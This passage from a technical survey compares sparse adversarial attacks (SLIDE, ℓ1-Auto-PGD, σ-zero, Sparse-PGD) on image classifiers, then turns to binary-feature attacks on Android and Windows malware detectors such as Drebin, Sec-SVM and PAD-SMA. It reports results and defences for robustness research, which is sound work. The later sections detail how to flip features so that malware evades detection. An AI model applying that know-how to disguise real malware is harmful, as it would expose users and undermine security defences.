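Few single values pass both tests, so the standard version adds the slopes of two values and searches over pairs. On handwritten digits, it reached the target class in 97% of cases and changed about 4% of the values (roughly 32 of 784). A CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs, and the ImageNet images that Carlini and Wagner used have about 36 billion. They could not run JSMA on the ImageNet images, and found that it succeeded far less often without the search over pairs.

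### SLIDE: a fixed share of the largest slopes

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, needed an ℓ1 attack fast enough to run thousands of times while training a network. Their sparse ℓ1 descent attack, SLIDE, selects a fixed share of the input values with the steepest slopes, such as the top 1%. It moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, then projects the result back onto the ℓ1 budget. It skips any value already at a bound that the step would cross.

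On CIFAR-10, the top 1% is 31 values. A step with a total length of 3.06 moves each of them by about 0.1, so four steps can use up a budget of 12.

In runs of up to 1,000 steps on undefended networks, SLIDE with a suitable share reached a much higher loss than the one-value step. It also beat a Frank–Wolfe attack, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that this attack's steps shrink too quickly for a non-convex loss. Korotkova and Katrutsa's Frank–Wolfe results are consistent with this, because they compared Frank–Wolfe with a version of PGD that changed nearly every value.

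SLIDE was also nearly as effective as the elastic-net attack (EAD), a slower method that penalises a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance. On a CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh had trained on ℓ1 attacks, both reduced accuracy to 66.6%. On another trained on ℓ∞ attacks, SLIDE reduced accuracy to 19.4% and EAD to 17.6%.

The best share depends on the network. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) ran SLIDE with five different shares on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 iterations and an ℓ1 budget of 12. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the networks. The last column shows their own attack, ℓ1-Auto-PGD, which sets the number of values automatically.

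| Defence | No attack | 0.1% (3 values) | 1% (31 values) | 3% (92 values) | 10% (307 values) | ℓ1-Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ℓ1 attacks | 87.1% | 74.5% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Training on ℓ2 attacks | 89.1% | 47.0% | 32.3% | 45.2% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| Training on ℓ∞ attacks | 90.3% | 41.4% | 19.7% | 24.2% | 64.4% | 13.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.4% | 28.2% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 41.4% |

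The default of 1% was best on eight of the 12 networks. A poor choice could make a network look much more robust than it was. With a share of 10%, SLIDE reduced the robust accuracy of the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks only to 64.4%, while ℓ1-Auto-PGD reduced it to 13.1%. On the last network, whose defence distorts the gradients, the sparsest steps worked best.

### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

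The ℓ1 budget restricts the attacker to the ℓ1 ball, a diamond-shaped region around the original image. The attacked image must also stay inside the pixel box. SLIDE projects onto the ball and then clips to the box, which gives a permitted image but not always the nearest one.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.8 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.5. A step would raise the first by 1.0 and the second by 0.4, but the first can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches the maximum of 1.

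| Method | Final change | Budget used | Squared distance from the intended point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Box, then ball | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Both together | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Projecting onto the ball first gives the whole budget to the first value, which can use less than half of it. Clipping then discards the rest, leaving the second value unchanged. Clipping first uses the whole budget, but the projection then undoes some of the useful change to the first value.

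The exact method works like the ordinary ℓ1 projection but also caps each change at the room available. It chooses the amount λ to subtract from every change so that the capped changes add up to the budget, or sets λ to zero if they already fit within it. In this example, λ is 0.1. Subtracting it leaves a change of 0.9 for the first value, which is capped at 0.2, and 0.3 for the second. Finding λ requires sorting a list with two entries per value, so computation time grows at the same rate as for the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

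Croce and Hein proved that projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping never gives a larger ℓ1 change than the exact projection, and often gives a smaller one. In their simulations, the loss of budget was greatest for steps that changed fewer than 50 values. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, and it became slightly stronger when they replaced its projection with the exact one.

The box also changes the steepest step when a single step uses the whole budget. As in the earlier linear example, the attacker moves the value with the largest slope to its bound, then the value with the next largest slope, and so on until the budget runs out. With a budget of 12 and pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the step changes 24.7 values on average.

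### How ℓ1-Auto-PGD adapts

Changing 25 values per step would still be slow at the start, so the first step of ℓ1-Auto-PGD changes a fifth of all values, or 614 on CIFAR-10. The total length of this step equals the budget, so with a budget of 12, each value moves by about 0.02.

After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts how many values differ between the original image and the best point so far. Each of its next steps changes two-thirds as many values. If this number is more than 5% below the previous one, the step length returns to the full budget and the attack resumes from the best point. Otherwise, it divides the step length by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Ordinary Auto-PGD adjusts only the step length and judges progress by the loss. In Croce and Hein's runs, the late steps changed roughly 24 values, close to the theoretical figure.

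A second version runs the first 30% of its iterations with three times the budget and the next 30% with twice the budget, and projects the result onto the smaller region each time the budget shrinks. The best points usually lie on the surface of the ℓ1 ball, where moving around is hard, and a larger budget lets the attack approach them through the interior.

With 100 iterations, this version beat all the rival attacks on 11 of the 12 networks, by more than 4 percentage points on six of them. The exception was the k-winners-take-all network, where a gradient-free random search reduced accuracy to 20.2%. The 100-iteration run took 27 seconds for 1,000 images on one test network, compared with 25 for SLIDE.

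The choice of sparsity also affects training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE attacks with a fixed share of 1%, it stayed robust to SLIDE, but partway through training its accuracy under ℓ1-Auto-PGD fell almost to zero. Tramèr and Boneh had seen similar overfitting and avoided it by choosing the share at random for each attack. A network trained on ten-step ℓ1-Auto-PGD attacks kept 59.7% accuracy against a collection of other attacks, 7.9 points more than the next best network in the comparison.

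### Why counting changed values is hard

An ℓ1 budget favours sparse changes but does not guarantee them. A budget of 12 spread evenly over 3,072 values allows each value to change by 0.0039, almost exactly one colour level. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) cites evidence that strong ℓ1 attacks find such non-sparse changes. An attacker who must leave most of the image untouched needs an ℓ0 budget, which limits the number of changed values.

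The ℓ0 budget is not convex. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each alter one value, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), alters two. The count also gives gradient descent no direction to follow, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and is flat everywhere else. Finding the smallest successful set of changes is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Projecting onto an ℓ0 budget of k values only requires keeping the k largest changes and setting the others to zero, with a small adjustment for the box constraint. The PGD₀ attack alternates this projection with gradient steps, but it often gets stuck. Suppose the budget is two values and the current changes are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The third change can replace the second only if it exceeds 0.6 in a single step. If it reaches only 0.2, the projection resets it to zero, and the next step starts from zero again.

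### How σ-zero works

The attack in Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaces the count with a smooth function. Each change δ_i contributes

δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

The contribution is 0 for an unchanged value and approaches 1 as the change grows.

| Change δ | Exact count | Smooth count | Slope of the smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.024 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.714 | 8.2 |
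| 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.016 |

Together the three changes have an exact count of 3 and a smooth count of 1.73. Descent follows the slopes, so it pushes the two small changes strongly towards zero and barely affects the large one. An ℓ1 penalty would push all three equally hard.

σ-zero looks for the smallest successful change and has no fixed budget. It minimises

max(J, 0) + (smooth count) / d,

where J is the score of the true class minus the best rival score and d is the number of values in the image. While the label is correct, J is positive and the attack mainly works on changing the label. Once the label is wrong, the first term is zero and the attack works only on reducing the count. Carlini and Wagner's attacks have to search for a weight that balances the two aims for each image, which σ-zero avoids. The printed objective also adds 1 while the label is correct, but this constant has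 no effect on the gradient.

Each iteration has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute slope.
2. Move every value against its scaled slope, multiplied by a step size η, and clip the result to the box.
3. Set to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ.
4. Reduce η, which starts at 1 and follows a cosine schedule.
5. Raise τ by 0.01η if the label is now wrong, and lower it by the same amount if it is still correct.

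The threshold starts at 0.3. The attack records the successful change with the fewest altered values and returns it at the end.

Suppose the gradient of J with respect to three values is initially (−4, 2, 1). The smooth count has no slope at an unchanged value, so J alone determines the first step. Dividing by 4 gives (−1, 0.5, 0.25), and with η = 1 the values change by (1, −0.5, −0.25) if the box constraint allows it. The threshold then sets the last change to zero, leaving (1, −0.5, 0).

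If this fools the network, only the smooth count still has a slope. After scaling, its slopes with respect to the two remaining changes are about 0.13 and −1. Later in the run, with η at 0.4, a step from the same point would give (0.95, −0.1, 0). A threshold near 0.3 would then remove the second change and leave one altered value. If altering one value doesn't fool the network, J becomes positive again and the attack adds changes back.

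In the example, the smooth count has a slope of only 0.016 at a change of 0.5, and the objective divides that slope by d. Without the scaling in step 1, a slope this small would hardly change the value.

Cinà and colleagues tested the attack's parts by removing them. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ1 attacks, the full attack changed a median of 32 values. The median rose to 65 without the scaling and to 3,070, nearly every value in the image, without the threshold. Keeping the threshold fixed at 0.3 still gave a median of 32, so adapting it made little difference there. They conclude that every part is essential, but they never removed the smooth count, so the test does not show how much it contributes.

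### Results on 18 networks

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other minimum-distance attacks on two networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. They used the same σ-zero settings throughout and ran 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 queries, per image. An attack could change a pixel's three colour values separately, and each changed value counted as one change.

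The table includes the two strongest competing attacks. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) takes simple gradient steps and adjusts its budget as it goes. The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) starts from another image that the network already assigns to a wrong class, and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. The first three numeric columns give the median number of changed values, and the last three give the seconds per image.

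| Network | FMN | BB | σ-zero | FMN, time | BB, time | σ-zero, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on attacks | 24 | 89 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.60 | 4.57 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 26 | 16 | 11 | 0.59 | 4.68 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ1 attacks | 52 | 34 | 32 | 0.24 | 5.28 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0.73 | 231.67 | 1.18 |
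| ImageNet transformer, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 58 | 31 | 23 | 4.28 | 178.06 | 5.72 |

On the undefended ImageNet network, changing five of about 150,000 input values was enough to cause misclassification for half the images. The medians count images that the network misclassifies without any attack as needing zero changes. On two other ImageNet networks, the median was zero for every attack, so it can't be used to rank the attacks.

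When allowed to change at most 24 values per image, σ-zero succeeded on 76.5% of images against the CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 66.0% for BB and 48.9% for FMN. Against the network trained on ℓ1 attacks, its lead over BB was smaller, at 38.6% to 36.5%. With no limit on the number of changed values, σ-zero fooled all 18 networks on every image.

σ-zero's lead over BB depends on having enough iterations. With only 100 iterations, BB had the lower median on seven of the 18 networks, σ-zero had the lower median on six, and they tied on the other five. BB still took about 20 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with less than one second for σ-zero.

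### Sparse-PGD: separate magnitudes and positions

Zhong and Liu approach the ℓ0 problem by splitting the perturbation into two parts:

δ = p × m, multiplied value by value.

The magnitude p specifies how much each value would change, and the mask m is 1 for each pixel the attack may change and 0 for the rest. The budget k limits the number of ones, and therefore the number of pixels changed. Changing 20 pixels can alter up to 60 colour values.

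The box is the only constraint on the magnitudes, so Sparse-PGD updates them with the signed steps of an ordinary ℓ∞ attack. For the mask, it keeps a continuous score for each pixel and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. This selection has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which pixels are selected. Sparse-PGD therefore leaves out the selection when it computes the gradient with respect to the scores, and treats the mask as a smooth function of them.

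If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, Sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with random ones. It keeps the magnitudes, so this works like a restart for the positions only.

Sparse-PGD has two versions, which differ in how they update the magnitudes. The projected version updates only the pixels in the current mask. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by a positive number derived from each pixel's score. This leaves the sign unchanged, so signed steps update every pixel with a non-zero gradient. A pixel outside the mask therefore already has a useful magnitude if the mask later includes it, whereas in PGD₀ every new value has to start from zero.

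The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each attack may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Sparse-RS is a random search that needs the network's scores but no gradients. The last column shows the results for Sparse-RS combined with both versions of Sparse-PGD.

| Training | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
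| Undefended | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6% | 21.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 89.8% | 17.2% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 80.7% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Sparse-PGD attacks | 89.8% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS against the networks trained on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and weaker against the other two defended networks. Zhong and Liu trained the last network with Sparse-PGD, and evaluating it with Sparse-PGD alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about 20 points. Its robust accuracy of 61.7% is still far above the 16.9% of the network trained on ℓ1 attacks.

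Zhong and Liu attribute the failures of gradient attacks to the non-convex budget, because projection can move an update far from the direction of the gradient. The budget has the same shape for every network, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Tramèr and Boneh found another cause in an MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3. Its first layer largely ignored a pixel until its brightness exceeded 0.3, so the gradient gave almost no information about which black pixels to brighten. SLIDE, which uses gradients, left this network with 66.9% accuracy, while an ℓ1 attack without gradients left it with 15.0%.

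But random search needs many trials. Sparse-PGD was much stronger than Sparse-RS on undefended networks and most defended ones when both ran for fewer than 1,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu could therefore use 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD in training, where random search was too weak to help.

The mask can also select whole shapes. For patches, Sparse-PGD keeps one score for each possible position and places the chosen shape on the mask at the position it selects. A single 5 × 5 patch reduced accuracy to 1.7% for the undefended network and to 26.7% for the network trained on scattered pixels, although the patch covers only 25 pixels. Training on 5 × 5 patches raised accuracy under this attack to 55.9%.

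### σ-zero against Sparse-PGD

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS at fixed budgets. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it found a successful perturbation within the budget. The gradient attacks ran for up to 1,000 iterations, and Sparse-RS for up to 2,000 because it needs no backward passes. The table gives the success rates, using the better version of Sparse-PGD for each network.

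| Network | Values allowed | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 24 | 72.5% | 66.4% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ2 attacks | 24 | 76.6% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ1 attacks (Fast-EG) | 24 | 49.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 100 | 89.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet transformer, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 100 | 45.9% | 66.3% | 78.8% |

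They report that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations, but their detailed results show more losses. With 24 values, a rival attack did better on five of the 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, though always by less than one point. On ImageNet, σ-zero won on all six networks, often by a wide margin. It also leads the ℓ0 attacks in a later benchmark.

More iterations helped random search most at the smallest budget. There, on the CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, five times as many iterations raised Sparse-RS's success rate from 72.5% to 82.9% and σ-zero's from 77.1% to 80.9%. With 50 values allowed, σ-zero stayed ahead, with 96.8% against 94.8%. This fits Zhong and Liu's finding that random search does best when the budget is small and there are fewer combinations to try.

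The two papers' figures for Sparse-PGD are not directly comparable. Zhong and Liu ran it for 10,000 iterations and counted pixels, while Cinà and colleagues ran it for 1,000 and counted single colour values, which its pixel mask was not designed for. The choice of networks also favoured gradient attacks, because none of the 18 had been trained on ℓ0 attacks. Against networks with that training, Sparse-PGD did 20 points worse than random search.

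## Binary features: Android malware detectors

Many malware detectors use binary features, each of which records only whether a program has some property. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, examines an app's files without running it and lists what it finds, such as the permissions the app requests and the system functions it calls. In the feature vector x, a 1 means that the app has the property and a 0 means that it does not. An attacker can only change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, so a gradient step of 0.3 gives a value that no app can have. In an image, by contrast, an attacker can raise a pixel by 0.02 and still have a valid image. Keyword counts in PDF files are also whole numbers, but an attacker can raise them gradually, from 4 to 5 and then to 6.

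### Estimating the effect of a flip

Flipping feature i changes it by +1 if it was 0 and by −1 if it was 1. The expression 1 − 2x_i gives the right change in both cases, so the linear approximation of the score g becomes

change in g ≈ (1 − 2x_i) · ∂g/∂x_i.

A flip with a negative estimate should help the attacker. If the slope is 0.8, adding the feature should raise the score by 0.8, and removing it should lower the score by the same amount. As with keyword counts, one gradient is enough to rank every possible flip.

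The estimate is exact for a linear detector. For other detectors it can be wrong even about a single flip, because the slope at 0 may not predict the score at 1. For example, the term x² − x has a slope of −1 at x = 0 but equals zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. Adding it to a detector would change the gradient but not the score of any app, so training on binary data would never reveal the difference.

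Interactions between features cause further errors. Take a detector with the score

g(x) = 0.5 + x1 + x2 − 3x1x2

and an app with neither feature. Both estimates are +1, and both are correct, since adding either feature alone raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5. An attack that accepts only improving flips stops here. Adding both features gives −0.5, which evades the detector.

Adding two features together can also fail when adding either one alone would evade the detector. With the score 0.5 − x1 − x2 + 2x1x2, adding either feature alone lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5. The gradient estimates for the two features add up to a change of −2, but adding both returns the score to 0.5.

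Attacks on text classifiers need a version of the estimate that changes two features at once. In a one-hot representation, each position in a sentence has one binary feature for every character in the alphabet, and exactly one of them is 1. Replacing an "a" with a "b" switches one feature off and another on. *HotFlip* (2017), an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates the rise in the loss as the slope for "b" minus the slope for "a". *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that one forward and one backward pass are enough to find the best replacement, and that a search over sequences of replacements keeps only the few most damaging at each step. The formula also works for whole words, and *OutFlip* (2021) describes two constraints meant to keep the meaning similar when words are replaced. Such constraints make the attack harder. According to the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network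 in Texts* (2019), HotFlip finds only a few successful examples with one or two flips under strict constraints.

### Drebin and evenly spread weights

Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine. The attack in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) goes through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, adding an absent feature if its weight is negative and removing a present one if its weight is positive, until it reaches the budget. One simulated attacker can only add features. A stronger one can also remove them, except for those from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. Because the classifier is linear, this greedy attack is optimal, as it is for the linear PDF detectors, so the measured curve is exact.

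Demontis and colleagues trained on 30,000 apps at a time, kept the 10,000 most informative features and averaged the results of ten runs. They set each detector to flag 1% of benign apps. A fully informed attacker could cut Drebin's detection rate to 60% by flipping two features.

Drebin was so easy to evade because it relied heavily on a few features. Its largest absolute weight was about 2.5 on average. For any linear detector, K flips can lower the score by at most

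K · max|w_i|,

so an app with a score of 3 might need only two flips if the largest weights are around 2.5, but would need at least seven if no weight exceeded 0.5. The defence, Sec-SVM, therefore trains the same kind of classifier with a lower and an upper bound on every weight. The training has to make up for the lost influence of the strongest features by using many weaker ones.

The number of flips is a better test of security than the largest weight, because dividing all the weights and the constant b by five would shrink the largest weight without making any app harder to disguise. Sec-SVM did well on this test, as its detection rate fell to 60% only after 15 flips. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, although going from 2 flips to 15 is an improvement of 7.5 times. An older defence, which averages 50 linear classifiers trained on random halves of the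 features, reduced the largest weight only to about 1.

Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than Drebin without an attack. It also needs many non-zero weights, which take more memory on a phone. Demontis and colleagues chose its weight bounds by testing several combinations on held-out data, and these bounds allowed larger positive weights than negative ones. Attacks on Sec-SVM therefore mostly removed features. This helps the defender, because removing a property from an app is usually harder than adding one.

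### Sparse and dense attacks on linear detectors

Capping the largest weight defends specifically against sparse attacks. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, argue that the best way to restrain the weights depends on the attack the defender expects, because the dual norm of the weights limits the attack's effect. The largest absolute weight limits a sparse ℓ1 attack, and the ℓ2 length of the weight vector limits a dense ℓ2 attack. An ordinary support vector machine already penalises the ℓ2 length. To resist sparse attacks, training should penalise the largest absolute weight instead.

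*Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) shows the effect on an image of a handwritten 9 that the attacker wants to pass off as an 8. The sparse attack could change pixels by a total of 3,000 grey levels, and the dense attack had an ℓ2 budget of 250. A negative score means the attack succeeded.

| Penalty on the weights | Score after the sparse attack | Score after the dense attack |
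|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length (ordinary machine) | −0.216 | 0.213 |
| Largest absolute weight | 0.112 | −0.163 |

Each detector resisted the attack that matched its penalty and failed against the other. The detection rates over the whole test set followed the same pattern. On spam, where Russu tried only sparse attacks, penalising the largest weight again worked better. Weighting errors on one class more heavily than errors on the other helped these linear detectors only slightly.

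Sparse and dense attacks are effectively equivalent when features are binary. Flipping K features gives an ℓ1 distance of K and an ℓ2 distance of √K, so an ℓ1 budget of 9 and an ℓ2 budget of 3 both allow up to nine flips. Because either budget limits the number of changed features, a detector like Drebin should be trained to limit the size of its largest weight.

The same fact undermines some of Russu's advice on nonlinear detectors. He recommends the RBF kernel against dense attacks and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖₁), against sparse ones. On vectors of zeros and ones, the ℓ1 distance equals the squared ℓ2 distance, so the two kernels are identical for the same γ. The bound he bases this advice on is also incomplete, because it includes the drop in score from moving away from malicious training examples but omits the further drop from moving towards legitimate ones. His PDF experiment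 compared only machines with Laplacian kernels, so it does not test the choice of kernel.

### One flip per step or several

A neural network's features can interact, so it matters how many of them an attack flips before it recomputes the gradient. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, compared four attacks on a network that classifies Windows programs. Each of its 22,761 features records whether a program calls a particular system function. The attacks may only add features. They maximise the network's loss, so a useful flip has a positive estimate. Each attack takes 50 steps:

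- Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips the one feature with the highest estimate.
- Bit gradient ascent (BGA) flips every feature whose estimate is at least as large as the root mean square of all the slopes.
- dFGSM takes signed steps of 0.02 between 0 and 1, and rounds the result with one fixed threshold.
- rFGSM takes the same steps, but rounds each feature with its own random threshold.

Suppose a program lacks four features, whose slopes are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. BGA adds the first two because their slopes exceed the root mean square of all four, 0.42, while BCA adds only the first, which has the largest slope. Both return the highest-loss vector they visited, which protects BGA when flipping many features at once lowers the loss.

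The table gives the share of malicious test programs that evaded the network after each kind of training. The last column covers an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "benign" output rather than its loss.

| Training | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| On dFGSM attacks | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
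| On rFGSM attacks | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| On BGA attacks | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| On BCA attacks | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |

Against the ordinary network, BCA, which flips one feature per step, did far worse than the three attacks that can flip several. However, BCA can add at most 50 features in 50 steps, while the others can add thousands, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues did not limit all four attacks to the same number of added features. The result therefore shows that 50 steps of BCA were too few, but not that BCA chooses its flips badly.

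The printed BCA rule also has a fault. It ranks all flips, including removals, and then cancels any removal of a feature that the original program had. If such a removal has the highest estimate, the vector and gradient stay the same, so every later step selects and cancels the same removal. Ranking only the permitted flips would avoid this. Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe the attack by Grosse and colleagues as similar to BCA, yet it evaded the ordinary network 99.7% of the time, which is another reason to doubt that single flips alone explain BCA's low score.

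Training on BCA attacks gave good protection against BCA and almost none against the rest. Training on rFGSM attacks worked best. The random thresholds in rFGSM produced more varied examples, and the network saw about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as in ordinary training. It still missed 35.0% of the programs under the attack by Grosse and colleagues. The four attacks in the comparison only add features, but *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) adapts projected gradient descent to both add and remove them.

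Greedy search on discrete data has a guarantee in some cases. Suppose that adding a feature never raises the score, and that a feature never lowers it by more when others have already been added. If the attacker measures the true effect of every candidate and always adds the best one, the total drop is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest drop possible with the same number of additions. A linear score meets the second condition because no feature changes the effect of another. The detector with the term −3x1x2 breaks both conditions, because each feature raises the score alone but the two lower it together. The guarantee generally does not apply to neural networks, and an attack that ranks flips by gradient only estimates their effects. Even where the guarantee holds, the drop may be too small to change the label. If the best ten additions would lower a score of 4 by 5, greedy search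 is guaranteed to lower it by only about 3.2.

### Rounding a continuous attack

Instead of flipping features one by one, an attacker can run an ordinary continuous attack between 0 and 1 and round its result. The rounding can easily undo the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compare three ways to do it:

- Deterministic rounding turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and smaller values into 0.
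- Randomised rounding treats each value as a probability, so 0.7 becomes 1 in 70% of cases.
- Prioritised rounding, their own method, starts again from the original vector. It flips the feature that the continuous attack changed most, queries the detector, then flips the next, and stops as soon as the detector reports a benign app.

Suppose a detector computes the score 1 − x1 − x2 − x3 and labels an app malicious if the score is 0 or higher. The app starts with none of the three features. A continuous attack ends at (0.45, 0.4, 0.35), where the score is −0.2. Deterministic rounding turns all three values into 0, which leaves the app unchanged. Randomised rounding succeeds only if it turns at least two of them into 1, which happens about 35% of the time. Prioritised rounding sets the first feature to 1, but the resulting score of 0 is still malicious, so it also sets the second, which lowers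 the score to −1.

Prioritised rounding should never do worse than deterministic rounding on the same continuous result. Deterministic rounding flips the features that changed by about half a unit or more. Prioritised rounding flips these features first, so it tries the same set unless it has already succeeded with fewer flips. It needs one forward pass per flip. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write that the order also reflects how important each feature is to the detector, but their printed algorithm sorts only by the size of the change.

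The experiments used apps from MalScan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps, with 10,000 Drebin features. Rounding weakened the Carlini–Wagner attack most. This attack minimises the ℓ2 distance, and changing four features by 0.5 each has the same ℓ2 length as changing one feature by 1, though the total change is twice as large. The attack therefore tends to make fractional changes to many features. The table compares prioritised rounding with the better of the two older methods. σ-zero is the sparse image attack from the previous section.

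| Network | Carlini–Wagner, older rounding | Carlini–Wagner, prioritised | σ-zero, older rounding | σ-zero, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.45% | 100% | 94.88% | 100% |
| Trained on rFGSM attacks | 26.10% | 68.36% | 78.64% | 85.95% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 37.18% | 65.37% | 81.31% | 92.56% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25% | 36.82% | 69.91% | 79.64% |

The undefended network withstood none of the attacks, but someone who tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack and the older rounding would have concluded that it withstood half of them.

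### σ-binary and PAD-SMA

PAD-SMA, the last defence in the table, has two networks. One classifies the app, and the other checks its features for signs of tampering. Its developers trained both on a mixture of attacks. In the version that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked most, the system labels an app malicious if the second network flags it, so the attacker has to get past both networks.

Their σ-binary attack builds on σ-zero, with the same smooth count of changed features and the same threshold that resets small changes to zero. It differs in three ways:

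1. It applies prioritised rounding after every gradient step, not just at the end, and records the successful binary vector with the fewest flips.
2. It adds the second network's score to the objective, with a weight that it finds by binary search.
3. Once the objective has settled, it moves the point at which it considers the attack good enough, from slightly inside the benign region to slightly outside it and back.

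The third change is there because the best continuous point may not round to the best binary vector. Rounding can turn a benign point into a malicious vector, or a point just on the malicious side into a benign one. Moving back and forth across the boundary gives the attack many different points to round.

The next table gives success rates with no limit on the number of flips. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran the gradient attacks for 10,000 iterations, with settings tuned for each defence. The mimicry attack makes malware resemble benign apps without using gradients.

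| Attack | Undefended | Trained on rFGSM | Trained on a mixture | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| Mimicry | 99.81% | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| PGD, ℓ1 steps | 100% | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ steps | 100% | 85.47% | 84.09% | 75.52% |
| PGD, ℓ2 steps | 100% | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
| σ-zero | 100% | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
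| σ-binary | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

In earlier tests by PAD-SMA's developers, also without a limit on changes, 15 gradient attacks all had success rates below 16.55%. σ-binary reached 94.56%, but it accounts for only part of the difference. With careful tuning and better rounding, the older attacks succeeded in 36.82% to 79.90% of cases, so σ-binary's success rate was about 15 percentage points higher than the best of theirs.

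The second network stopped almost all attacks that did not take it into account. When σ-binary targeted only the malware classifier, it evaded the complete system in 3.32% of cases. But PAD-SMA also flagged 10.43% of benign apps, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network.

Results at a fixed number of flips are more informative than results with no limit. An attacker who could flip every feature freely could copy the feature vector of any benign app that the detector accepts, so a perfect solver would always succeed. The last column gives the median number of flips in successful attacks.

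| Network | Up to 10 flips | Up to 50 flips | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.75% | 100% | 4 |
| Trained on rFGSM attacks | 51.35% | 92.01% | 10 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 23.32% | 65.17% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 13 |

PAD-SMA had the lowest attack success rate when the number of flips was unlimited, but the simpler network trained on a mixture of attacks resisted σ-binary better at both of these budgets.

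### From feature vectors to working apps

To evade the detector in practice, an attacker who has changed an app's list of zeros and ones still needs a working app that does what the original did and gives exactly the changed list when the detector extracts its features. Image attacks don't need this step because the attacker can give the changed image directly to the classifier.

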